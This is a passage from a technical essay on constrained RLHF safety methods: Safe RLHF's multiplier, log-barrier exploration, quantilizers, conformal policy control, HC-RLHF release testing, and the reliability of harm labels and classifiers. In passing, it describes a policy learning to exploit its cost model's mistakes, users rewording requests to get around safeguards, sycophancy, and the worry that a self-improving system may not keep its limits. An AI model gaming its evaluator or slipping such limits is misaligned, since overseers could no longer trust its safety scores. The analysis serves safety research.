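Dai and colleagues first require every response to have a cost of at most 0. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, and hardly any language model could meet it, since a model gives almost any text some probability. They therefore limit the expected cost instead. This is a much weaker requirement because cost is a score, not a yes-or-no measure of harm, so low scores can offset high ones. If three responses in ten score 3.5 and the other seven −1.5, the average is 0 and the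 model meets the limit, although 30% of its responses are harmful. In the second and third rounds of training, the team tightened the limit to −3, which makes harmful responses less likely but still doesn't cap their share.

To enforce the limit, training subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is $\lambda J$, where $J$ is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit and $\lambda$ is the multiplier, which acts as a price on harm. After each update, the multiplier changes according to

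$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda J.$$

With $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\lambda = 1$, the multiplier rises to 1.08 if the expected cost is 2 points above the limit and falls to 0.92 if it is 2 points below.

Over three rounds, the share of harmful responses on a set of mostly provocative test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the model also became more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values in place of the moving multiplier, and none worked as well. About one response in 41 was still harmful, and the 2.45% figure covers only the finished model, not the intermediate policies during training.

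### Why the multiplier reacts too late

Primal-dual methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a multiplier on the constraint. They tend to violate the constraint before they converge, because the multiplier rises only while the policy is in violation.

Suppose a single number $x$ describes how boldly a model answers. Each unit of boldness lowers expected safety by one percentage point, and the starting model, at $x = 0$, has a margin of 2 points. A little more boldness adds helpfulness at a rate of $4 - x$, so without a constraint the best value would be 4. With the constraint it is 2. The multiplier that holds the policy there is also 2, since the penalty then exactly cancels the gain. Each step changes both numbers at once:

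$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - x - \lambda), \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \max\{0,\ \lambda - \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - x)\}.$$

| Step | Boldness | Margin (points) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | −1.5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.1 | −1.1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | −0.6 | 2.6 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 |

The policy reaches the boundary at step 1, when the multiplier is still 0, so no penalty slows it down. The multiplier has to rise to 2, but each step adds only half the current violation, so the violations must total 4 points first. Five policies in a row violate the constraint, and if each served live users, they would face the extra harm. The policy crosses the boundary again at step 14, this time by at most 0.27 points.

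Starting the multiplier higher delays the first violation but doesn't prevent it. If the multiplier starts at 4, twice the right value, it falls while the policy is well inside the boundary, and the first violation comes at step 5 instead of step 2.

### A proof about the average policy

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that methods of this kind converge even without a reward model or a cost model. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues of the earlier sections.) Judges compare pairs of conversations for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and they also say whether a single conversation is harmless. For the first of the team's two methods, the bound on the violation after $T$ updates is, leaving out constants,

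$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,b - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} V_g(\pi_t)\right]_+ \le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log J}{J}} + \gamma^H\right),$$

where $J$ is now the number of judges per question, $H$ is the length at which the method cuts off conversations, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as 0. The gap in helpfulness has the same bound. More updates shrink only the first term, so with few judges some error remains however long training runs.

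The average over policies is inside the brackets, so feasible policies can offset infeasible ones. In the boldness example, every violation raises the multiplier and every positive margin lowers it, so the multiplier tracks their running total. Because it settles at 2, the margins of the first 1,000 policies add up to about −2 points, an average of −0.002. By this measure the run is almost perfect, even though some policies fell 1.5 points short. A conservative bandit's floor is stricter because it must hold after every round, not just on average at the end.

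The first method needs comparisons that start from every possible state and action, which is infeasible for text. The second avoids this by changing the policy's parameters in a random direction and asking judges to compare conversations from the changed policy with conversations from the original. Methods that measure a slope by trying nearby points are called zeroth-order methods. They expose people to the changed policies as well as the original, and Liu, Kline and Wei run the changed policies without checking their safety.

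The changed policies may also differ a lot from the original. In the theorem for this method, the parameters are the response probabilities themselves. With 256 judges per question, its formula gives a change of at least 0.9 under the Bradley–Terry model. The team's test problem has 40 such probabilities, so a change of 0.9 moves a typical one by about 14 percentage points. This second method is the competitor that often broke its constraint in the earlier language-model test.

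*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) leaves a similar gap. Its algorithm trains a series of policies and returns one at random, so its safety guarantee is again an average over the series. One version adds exploration bonuses that raise the probability of responses the existing data cover poorly. These bonuses provably make the final result less dependent on the original data, but the theorem does not limit how harmful those responses can be to the people who judge them.

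### Keeping every policy feasible

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets a stricter requirement: every policy that the algorithm runs to collect data must satisfy every constraint, including the perturbed policies that it runs only to measure a slope. Its algorithm, ZO-LBPG, replaces the multiplier with a log barrier. It maximizes

$$V_r(\pi) + \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log m_i(\pi),$$

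where $k$ is the number of constraints, $m_i$ is the margin of constraint $i$, and $\eta$ is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the objective strongly discourages policies close to the boundary.

In the gradient of this objective, constraint $i$ has weight $\eta/m_i$, which acts as a multiplier. With $\eta = 0.05$, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05 and 10 at a margin of 0.005. The weight therefore rises as the policy approaches the boundary, before any violation. In the boldness example, a barrier with $\eta = 0.5$ would hold the policy at about 1.78, slightly below the best feasible value of 2. A smaller $\eta$ gives up less helpfulness but leaves a thinner margin.

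The algorithm has to learn the margins and slopes from people's judgments. Each update has three steps:

1. The current policy answers a sample of prompts, and several judges say whether each response is acceptable under each constraint. The algorithm converts the share of judges who accept a response into a score. Under the logistic formula, a share $p$ gives $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so 73% gives a score of 1. The average score over all the responses is the estimated margin.
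2. For each of many prompts, the algorithm moves the parameters a short distance in a random direction, and the perturbed policy answers the same prompt. Judges say which of the two responses is more helpful and which is more harmless, and the algorithm combines their choices into a slope for helpfulness and one for each constraint.
3. The algorithm moves the parameters along the slope of the barrier objective, by a distance that it calculates from the margins.

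In step 1, the algorithm subtracts an allowance for error from the estimated margin and uses the resulting lower confidence bound. If the estimate is 0.30 and the allowance is 0.06, it uses a margin of 0.24, which raises the constraint's weight from 0.17 to 0.21. The policy therefore turns away from the boundary sooner when the estimate is more uncertain.

Step 2 uses a different direction for each pair of responses. Liu, Kline and Wei use one direction for all the pairs in an update, so adding pairs gives a more accurate estimate of the slope in that direction but no information about the slope in other directions. Such estimates are right on average over many updates, but they can't show that a particular update is safe.

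The two responses in a pair also share a random seed. A language model picks each word by drawing a random number and checking which word's interval contains it. Suppose the first word is always "yes" or "no", and the original policy picks "yes" 60% of the time and the perturbed policy 62%. With the same random number, their first words differ only if the number falls between 0.60 and 0.62, which happens 2% of the time. With independent numbers, they would differ 48% of the time, nearly always because of the draws rather than the perturbation. Sharing the seed removes most of this noise, which matters because the algorithm divides each difference by the size of the perturbation. Sharing doesn't change the risk from either response, since each response on its own is as likely as before.

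ZO-LBPG explores only in a limited sense, because it chooses its directions at random rather than selecting pairs whose comparison would be especially informative. The efficiency gains of active exploration therefore don't necessarily apply to it.

### Never more than half a margin

A barrier alone doesn't prevent violations, because one long step could jump across the boundary. If $\underline{m}$ is the lower bound on a margin, ZO-LBPG limits the length of the step to

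$$u \le \frac{\underline{m}}{\sqrt{M\underline{m}} + 2s},$$

where $s$ is an upper bound on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step, and $M$ limits how quickly that rate can itself change. The margin can then fall by at most $us + \tfrac{1}{2}Mu^2$, which is never more than half of $\underline{m}$. For instance, if $\underline{m}$ is 0.20, $s$ is 0.5 and $M$ is 1, the longest permitted step is 0.138, and it uses up at most 0.079 of the margin. If $\underline{m}$ is only 0.02, the longest step is 0.018. With several constraints, the strictest limit applies, and a further limit makes sure that the step improves the barrier objective.

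Halving a positive margin never gives zero, so the policy stays feasible. But twenty halvings would reduce a margin of 0.20 to about 0.0000002, which is too small to measure or to leave room for a perturbed policy. The proof therefore also has to show that the barrier pushes the policy back before the margin gets that small.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The safety theorem assumes that the judges follow a known formula, such as the logistic one, and that the algorithm collects enough judgments for its estimates to be accurate. It also needs three things from the problem itself:

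- **A feasible start.** The operator knows a policy that satisfies every constraint with some margin to spare. The trusted model will do if the operator has measured its safety.
- **Known smoothness constants.** The operator knows how fast expected safety can change as the parameters move, and how fast that rate can change.
- **A way back.** At every parameter setting, some single direction improves all the nearly active constraints (those with small margins) at a rate of at least $\ell$.

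If the estimates in each update are accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$, then with probability at least $1 - T\delta$ every policy in a run of $T$ updates has margins of at least $c\eta$, and every perturbed policy has margins of at least $c\eta/2$. The constant is

$$c = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{\ell}{18kL}\right)^k,$$

where $L$ is the most that expected safety can change per unit of movement in the parameters. The perturbed policies are safe because the algorithm keeps each perturbation below $c\eta/(2L)$, so it can use up at most half of the guaranteed margin.

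The number of constraints $k$ appears in the exponent, so the guaranteed margin shrinks exponentially. The following values are for $\eta = 0.05$ and the most favourable case, in which $\ell$ equals $L$:

| Constraints | $c$ | Guaranteed margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0042 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.000058 |
| 3 | 0.0000095 | 0.00000048 |
| 14 | $4 \times 10^{-34}$ | $2 \times 10^{-35}$ |

The last row would apply to an operator who turned each of Safe RLHF's 14 categories of harm into a separate constraint. If $L$ is 1, the perturbations would have to be smaller than $10^{-35}$, which a computer would normally lose to rounding. The guarantee describes the worst case, though, and actual margins can be far larger. In a simulation with three constraints, the smallest margin of any policy that ZO-LBPG ran was 0.048.

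Of the three assumptions, the feasible start is the most reasonable. Nobody knows the smoothness constants of a large language model. For their language-model test, the researchers set the curvature limit $M$ to five times the largest value they had measured, but the curvature could exceed that limit where they did not measure it. Fiedler and colleagues raised a similar objection to SafeOpt, whose users also guess an unknown constant.

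When constraints conflict, there may be no small parameter change that moves the model back from all of their limits. Suppose one constraint limits dangerous medical advice and another limits refusals to answer urgent medical questions. If the model is close to both limits, making it more cautious reduces dangerous advice but increases refusals. A more knowledgeable model could improve on both, but a small parameter change may not be enough to make the model more knowledgeable.

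The theorem's probability guarantee also weakens as the run gets longer, because the chances of failure at each update add up. The language-model test used $\delta = 0.1$, so the bound $1 - T\delta$ reaches zero after ten updates. To be 99% sure over 300 updates, an operator would need a $\delta$ of about 0.00003, which would require larger allowances for error or more judgments. The test is still evidence that the method works in practice, but its settings were too loose for the theorem to guarantee the result.

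### What a feasible policy can still do

Even if all the assumptions hold, ZO-LBPG bounds only the expected safety of each policy, averaged over prompts, responses and the turns of a conversation. This extends the policy-level guarantee to every policy whose responses people judge. It rules out the sequence of infeasible policies in the boldness example, but a feasible policy can still produce harmful responses.

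How many harmful responses a feasible policy can give depends on the scale and the threshold. In the language-model test, safety ran from 0 to 5 and the threshold was 2.25. The scores came from a cost model trained by Dai and colleagues, whose boundary between harmful and harmless falls at about 1.7 on this scale. A policy that gave half its users responses scoring 3.5 and the other half responses scoring 1 would average 2.25 and count as feasible, even though half of its responses were harmful.

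A yes-or-no measure of harm and a stricter threshold would help, but all the permitted harm could still fall on people asking about medicines, and the limit would treat a rude reply the same as one recommending a fatal dose if both count as harmful. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object to average constraints because they can miss rare but severe harm. *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, their paper, replaces the average cost with a measure more sensitive to the worst outcomes.

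An operator who keeps using constraints on averages could add a separate one for medical prompts. But going from one constraint to two makes ZO-LBPG's guaranteed margin at least 72 times smaller, and the permitted perturbations shrink with it.

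## Limiting departure from a trusted model and testing updates first

Constrained training needs an estimate of how harmful each new policy is. An operator who knows the trusted model's harm rate can limit harm without that estimate by capping how much more often the new policy gives any particular response than the trusted model does.

### Harm and the likelihood ratio

Suppose that the new policy $\pi$ never gives a response more than $\beta$ times as often as the trusted model $\pi_0$. (In this section $\beta$ is this limit, not the strength of the KL penalty.) Then

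$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\,c(x,y) \;\le\; \beta\, C(\pi_0),$$

because the fraction is at most $\beta$ and the cost is never negative. If the trusted model's harm rate is 0.1% and $\beta$ is 5, the new policy's harm rate is at most 0.5%.

Unlike constraints on average cost, the inequality also holds for each prompt separately and for every definition of harm. Good answers about recipes therefore can't offset bad ones about medicines, and the inequality covers even kinds of harm that nobody has thought to label.

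The idea is about a decade old. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer". It ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the actions people would normally take, by estimated usefulness, and picks at random from the top 10%. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most ten times as high. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm has higher estimated usefulness.

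The bound fails for costs that can be negative. In the earlier example of a policy that met Safe RLHF's limit, 30% of responses had a cost of 3.5 and the rest had a cost of −1.5, for an average of 0. Doubling the share of bad responses raises the average to 1.5, but the bound would allow at most twice the original average, which is still 0. Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) proves a weaker bound for this case, which allows exactly this increase. If there is no limit on how good outcomes can be, quantilization has no guarantee. An operator should therefore apply the inequality to a harm rate, not to a score like the one in Safe RLHF.

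The usual KL penalty cannot replace a limit on the ratio. It limits the ratio for the exactly optimal policy, as the analysis of greedy sampling showed, but that limit is enormous at the penalties used in practice. A policy that is not fully optimized can have a small divergence and a huge ratio. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million to 1% and all other responses keep their relative probabilities, the ratio is 10,000 but the divergence is only about 0.08.

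A limit on the ratio is also stricter than it looks, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words. If training makes each word of a 100-word response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely. With $\beta = 5$, each word can become only 1.6% more likely on average.

### Choosing two responses from sixteen

The exploring system of Asghari and colleagues chooses two of sixteen responses, which can make the harm rate up to eight times as high as it would be for a random pair. If each response is harmful with probability $p$, the chosen pair can contain a harmful response only if at least one of the sixteen is harmful. The probability of a harmful response in the pair is therefore at most $16p$, compared with $2p$ for a random pair.

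But $p$ is the harm rate of the current policy, which changes after every batch of 64 prompts. The experiment's 200,000 prompts make 3,125 batches. Even if no update raised any response's probability by more than 0.1% of its previous value, that probability could reach 23 times its starting value by the end. With a limit of 1% per update, it could reach $3 \times 10^{13}$ times its starting value. That system's penalty doesn't prevent this drift, because it isn't tied to the starting model. An operator who wants a bound in terms of the trusted model's harm rate $p_0$ has to limit each response's probability to at most $\beta$ times its probability under that model. The pair then contains a harmful response with probability at most $16\beta p_0$, which is 8% when $p_0 = 0.1\%$ and $\beta = 5$.

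The sampling settings also matter. Asghari and colleagues evaluate their models by always taking the most likely next word-piece, but they generate candidates by sampling each word-piece from the five most likely. Under the first setting, the trusted model gives only one response to each prompt. If an operator measured its harm rate that way, every other candidate would have an infinite ratio, and the operator could infer nothing about it from the measured rate.

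### Conformal policy control

If the operator can tolerate a harm rate of 5% and the trusted model's is 1%, the inequality allows a ratio of 5. This assumes the worst case, in which the harmful responses gain the most probability. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, set the limit from data instead. In the simplest case, with one new policy, their method works as follows:

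1. The trusted model answers a sample of prompts, and someone labels each response as harmful or harmless.
2. The company trains a new policy $\pi_t$ by any method it likes.
3. For a trial value of $\beta$, the method clips the new policy. It cuts the probability of each response to at most $\beta$ times its probability under the trusted model, then renormalizes, scaling all the probabilities so that they add up to 1:

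$$\pi^{(\beta)}(y \mid x) \propto \min\{\pi_t(y \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\}.$$

4. It estimates the harm rate of the clipped policy from the trusted model's labelled responses. Each one counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio, so a response that the clipped policy gives five times as often counts five times.
5. It adds one imaginary harmful response with the largest possible weight, because nobody knows what the next user will see.
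6. It starts with a $\beta$ so small that the clipped policy equals the trusted model, then raises $\beta$ in steps. When the adjusted harm rate exceeds the tolerance, it stops and uses the last value that passed.

Nobody has to read the new policy's responses before the operator sets the limit.

Suppose that every prompt has three possible responses. The trusted model gives an ordinary one 90% of the time, a more helpful one 9% and a harmful one 1%. The new policy gives them 30%, 60% and 10% of the time. Clipping has these effects:

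| $\beta$ | Ordinary | More helpful | Harmful | Largest ratio after renormalizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 5 |
| 10 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 10 |

Renormalizing can push the final ratio above $\beta$, so an operator who also applies the harm inequality has to use the final ratio in it instead of $\beta$.

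With a tolerance of 5%, the ideal $\beta$ is 3. If the operator has 1,000 labelled responses in exactly the trusted model's proportions, the estimate at $\beta = 3$ is 5%, but the imaginary response raises it to 5.5%. The search therefore stops at a $\beta$ of about 2.52, where the more helpful response has a probability of 41%. With 100 labelled responses, the search stops at about 1.03, and that probability falls to 23%.

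The search runs from cautious to bold to reduce selection bias. If the operator estimated the harm rate at every $\beta$ and picked the boldest policy that seemed safe, the choice would favour policies whose harm had been underestimated by chance. Stopping at the first failure reduces this bias but can be too cautious, because harm doesn't always increase with $\beta$. Suppose the new policy gave the harmful response 2% of the time and the more helpful one 68%. Clipping would then give harm rates of up to 4% at intermediate values of $\beta$. With a tolerance of 3%, the search would stop at a $\beta$ of about 1.3 even with perfect data, although the unclipped policy would be safe. With a tolerance of 5%, it would accept the unclipped policy, and the more helpful response would become 7.6 times as likely, a larger increase than the inequality alone allows.

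Rejection sampling avoids having to add up the probabilities of all possible texts, which renormalizing a language model directly would require. The system draws a response from the new policy and keeps it with probability $\min\{1, \beta\pi_0/\pi_t\}$; otherwise it draws again. In the example, where $\beta = 2.5$, the system always keeps the ordinary response, keeps the more helpful one 37.5% of the time and the harmful one 25% of the time, and needs 1.8 draws on average. When $\beta$ is small, it is more efficient to draw from the trusted model and reject some of its responses.

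The method is hard to combine with choosing two responses from sixteen, because it needs the probability that the system shows each response, and a rule based on disagreement gives no simple formula for that probability. An operator could instead apply the method to the policy that writes the candidates and divide the tolerance by eight. To keep the harm rate of the displayed responses below 1%, the policy's harm rate would have to stay below 0.125%.

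### The theorem and the weights used in practice

The theorem assumes that the trusted model's harm rate is within the tolerance $\alpha$, that costs lie between 0 and $B$, and that all the policies give positive probability to the same responses. It also assumes that the search finds a valid $\beta$. The expected cost of the chosen policy is then at most

$$\alpha + \max\{\alpha,\, B-\alpha\}\;\epsilon,$$

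where $\epsilon$ measures how unstable the search is. It limits the expected relative change in the chosen $\beta$ when one labelled example replaces another.

The extra term is necessary because some selection bias remains. Prinster and colleagues construct a case in which a closely related method with the same cautious search has an expected loss 1.5 times the tolerance. In the example with 1,000 responses, replacing an ordinary response with a harmful one lowers $\beta$ from 2.52 to 2.17, a relative change of 16%. With 100 responses, the change is 67%. Most replacements change $\beta$ much less, so the average change is far smaller.

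With $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a tolerance of 5% gives a bound of 5.95%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a tolerance of 0.1% gives a bound of 1.1%, eleven times what the operator asked for. The guarantee is therefore much less useful at the low harm rates that a public chatbot needs.

The theorem also requires exact weights, which nobody can compute for a long run. After several updates, the data come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier data, so the exact weights involve every possible order of the observations. Twenty observations have $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders. Prinster and colleagues instead treat the past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from a sample that may miss the response with the largest weight. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds with these approximations, so the evidence is experimental. None of the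 experiments controls a chatbot's policy, and the one that controls a language model uses it to design artificial sequences of 32 symbols.

### Testing an update before release

Conformal policy control weakens a harmful policy until it is acceptable. A company can instead leave the policy unchanged and release it only with good evidence that it is safe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with HC-RLHF, a method that adds a test to Safe RLHF.

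They first set aside some prompts for the test. On the rest, they train the model to be as helpful as possible under a pessimistic cost limit,

$$\text{average cost} + K \times \text{standard deviation of cost} \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. Training checks the model against the same data many times, so the average cost can look better than it is. The extra term compensates for this and makes the model more likely to pass the test. With the team's settings it is more than twice the allowance in the test itself.

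The finished model then answers the $m$ held-out prompts, and the cost model scores the responses. The model passes if

$$\bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cost, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $\delta$, the permitted probability of error, is 0.1, $t$ is about 1.28. Suppose the average is −0.2, the standard deviation is 5 and the threshold is 0. With 4,000 prompts the upper bound is −0.1, so the model passes. With 100 prompts the bound is 0.45, and it fails.

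According to the theorem, the method releases a model with an expected cost above $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$. An unsafe model can pass only if the upper bound falls below its true expected cost, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The proof assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for thousands of varied scores but not for rare, yes-or-no harm. If a model harms one user in 1,000, a test of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of finding no harm, and the formula then gives an upper bound of zero.

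If the model fails the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". The practitioner then decides what to do and may go back to the base model. Chittepu and colleagues define this outcome as safe, but it is safe in practice only if whatever the company runs instead is safe. A failure also doesn't prove that the new model is harmful, since there may have been too few prompts to show that it is safe.

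They trained three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. According to their cost model, at least 97% of the responses from each were safe. A GPT-4-class model also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 100 prompts:

| Model | More helpful (win / tie / lose) | More harmless (win / tie / lose) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | 55 / 15 / 30 | 46 / 25 / 29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 / 14 / 29 | 49 / 18 / 33 |

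The gains in helpfulness are fairly clear, but the gains in harmlessness are small enough that chance could explain them.

To check the guarantee, the team ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with $\delta = 0.1$, and none of the runs returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen only about 4% of the time. But all 30 candidates passed the test, so a test that approved everything would have given the same result. The experiment is evidence that pessimistic training works, but it provides very little evidence about whether the test catches unsafe models.

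In another experiment, with LLaMA3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0 to −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two lowest. Each result comes from a single run, which they acknowledge is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

### When the prompts change

Both methods assume that future prompts resemble the ones in the data. Suppose the trusted model's harm rate is 2% on questions about medicines and 0.1% on everything else. If questions about medicines go from 1% of prompts to 10%, its overall harm rate rises from about 0.12% to 0.29%. A limit on the ratio holds for each prompt, so a policy with a final ratio of 5 still stays below five times the trusted model's harm rate, which is now 1.45%. But the tolerance that conformal policy control calibrated on the old prompts and the test that HC-RLHF passed on them no longer apply.

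Prinster and colleagues reply that an operator can monitor for such shifts and recalibrate, or accept some excess risk. They also concede that their marginal guarantee suits decisions about a whole population better than decisions about a particular user. Chittepu and colleagues note that users may reword harmful requests to get around safeguards, and leave the problem of changing prompts to future work.

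### When the labels are wrong

If annotators miss half of all harm at random, a tolerance of 5% permits 10%. If they consistently miss one kind of harm, such as wrong doses, neither method counts it. In conformal policy control, the final likelihood ratio still limits how much more common wrong doses can become, while HC-RLHF has only its KL penalty to restrain them.

A more serious problem with HC-RLHF is that the same cost model guides training and scores the test. Held-out prompts show whether low cost scores carry over to new questions, but they can't reveal whether the policy has learned to exploit the cost model's mistakes. The team's helpfulness results suggest how far the scores of a model used in training could differ from an outside judge's. When both methods gave safe responses, the team's own reward model scored Qwen2.5-3B trained with HC-RLHF above the Safe RLHF version 92% of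 the time. The outside judge rated it higher in 66% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The two evaluations used different prompts, so this comparison is rough.

The meaning of the threshold is also unclear. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point. If every cost were 10 points higher, the model would fit the comparisons equally well, but a policy that passed at a threshold of 0 might fail. The theorem still holds for the scores, but a threshold of 0 does not mean "harmless" unless someone has checked it against labelled responses. This seems to me the weakest part of the method and the easiest to fix.

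### When updates keep coming

A $\delta$ of 0.1 applies to one test. If a company tests ten unsafe models on fresh prompts, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%. At Cursor's fastest pace for Composer, a company would run about 1,750 tests a year. Keeping the yearly probability of releasing an unsafe version below 5% would require a $\delta$ of about 0.00003 for each test. That only triples the allowance for error, because $t$ rises from 1.28 to about 4. Using fresh prompts each time is also practical, since a cost model does the scoring. Reusing prompts would be worse, because developers who adjust a model after each failure gradually fit it to the test. HC-RLHF corrects for repeated checks during training but not for repeated tests of successive updates.

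Conformal policy control was designed for repeated updates. With exact weights, its theorem limits the expected harm in each round, so the guarantee has no failure probability that accumulates over rounds. The method also clips every new policy against the original trusted model. If a company instead used each release as the next trusted model and allowed a ratio of 2 each time, the ratio to the original could reach 1,024 after ten releases.

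*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises a related objection to quantilizers: a system that improves itself or builds new systems has no particular reason to keep the limit. It also asks where trusted distributions come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk, since loosening the limit may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. Prinster and colleagues partly answer both questions. The trusted distribution can be any existing policy whose risk the operator accepts, and the operator states a tolerance for harm and lets the data determine the ratio. The answer is partial because someone still has to measure that risk correctly.

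### Behaviour the trusted model never shows

If the trusted model never gives a response, any multiple of its probability is still zero, so clipping prevents the new policy from giving it. Carey proves that any strategy that takes actions the trusted model never takes can do unlimited hidden harm, because nothing is known about those actions. Clipping avoids this problem, but it also rules out any good responses that the trusted model never gives.

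Rare responses stay rare under this limit, even though language models give nearly every text some probability. With a final ratio of 5, a response that the trusted model gives once in a million times can appear at most five times in a million. Advocates of exploration most want to try rare responses like this.

Some harm also comes from combinations of ordinary responses. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, where small departures can add up. If each reply in a conversation may be twice as likely as under the trusted model, a particular sequence of ten replies can be 1,024 times as likely. To control this harm, an operator would have to limit the ratio for the whole conversation, which leaves even less room for change in each reply.

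HC-RLHF has no such limit on novelty, because it tests the new policy's own responses. It can approve a policy that answers in ways the trusted model never would, if its answers to held-out prompts score well. But the cost model that scores those answers was trained on people's judgments of other responses, and its scores are least reliable for answers unlike any of them.

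## Whether human feedback can show what is harmful

All the methods so far assume that someone or something can tell a harmful response from a harmless one. A deployed chatbot gets most of its feedback from users, who show which responses they like. This is weak evidence about harm, partly because comparisons only rank responses against each other and partly because people often like responses that are bad for them or for others.

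### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons reveal only differences between safety scores, so they can't show whether two responses are both safe or both harmful. The unknown baseline of the scores can also differ from prompt to prompt, because adding any number $b(x)$ to the safety scores of all the responses to prompt $x$ changes none of the comparisons between them.

One prompt in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of human safety judgments, asks how to hack into a government database and steal classified information. Both responses recommend deceptive emails carrying malware. Annotators judged the second response less harmful, and a comparison records only that judgment. They also labelled each response separately, and those labels put both in the most severe class of harm.

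An operator can fix the level with an anchor, a response whose absolute safety is already known. Comparisons with the anchor then fix the level of every other response to the same prompt, but not of responses to other prompts, since $b(x)$ can differ for each prompt. If people also compared responses to different prompts, only one unknown number would remain for the whole system, and a single anchor would determine it. An operator who uses a standard refusal as the anchor can't assume it is safe for every prompt, since refusing to help someone who has just taken an overdose is unsafe.

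The other way is to ask for absolute judgments. Dai and colleagues do this with their safe and unsafe labels, and so does ZO-LBPG, the method from *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A single yes-or-no label shows only which side of the harm threshold a response is on. If the response is safe, anything less harmful is safe too, but if it is unsafe, a less harmful alternative may still be unsafe, as in the database example.

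### Who could supply the labels

Human feedback on harm usually comes from trained annotators, who often disagree. Dai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed with each other on harmlessness 66.53% of the time. If there were two options and errors were independent, each worker would have been right about 79% of the time. In the PKU-SafeRLHF project, crowdworkers and the quality control team agreed 85.1% of the time, but the annotators saw GPT-4's suggested label and reasoning before they decided, which may have raised agreement.

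A cost model learns from human labels and adds its own errors. The version that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds matched the human safe or unsafe label for 85.83% of test responses. It identified the more harmful of two responses only 70.44% of the time.

Automatic classifiers are faster and cheaper, but their quality varies enormously. Ji and colleagues tested five on their own data:

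| Classifier | Harmful responses flagged | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues' own | 94% | 7.65% |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta, 2024) | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) | 59% | 5.54% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 11% | 5.33% |
| OpenAI Moderation API (2023) | 5% | 0.2% |

The first classifier had the advantage of training on the same kind of data, and the others are now old. Even its error rates would cause trouble on live traffic, where harm is much rarer than in this dataset. If 1,000 responses in a million are harmful, it flags 940 of them and about 76,400 harmless ones. The flag rate is then 7.7%, when the true harm rate is 0.1%, so an operator who treated every flag as harm would reject any policy under a 1% limit. An operator who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

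$$\text{harm rate} = \frac{\text{flag rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

The correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate, though. If that rate were really 7.75% instead of 7.65%, the formula would give a harm rate of 0.22%, more than twice the true value. False alarms are probably rarer on ordinary requests than on prompts written to provoke harm, but the operator would still have to know the rate this precisely. Human reviewers could check the flagged responses instead, but they would have to review about 82 for each harmful one they found.

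*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), describes a grader for a subtler problem, sycophancy, which it defines as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 275 of 299 examples (92%).

Users are the cheapest source of feedback. A thumbs up or down measures their approval, although it rates one response by itself and so looks like the absolute judgment that a comparison lacks. OpenAI found in April 2025 that approval can be misleading.

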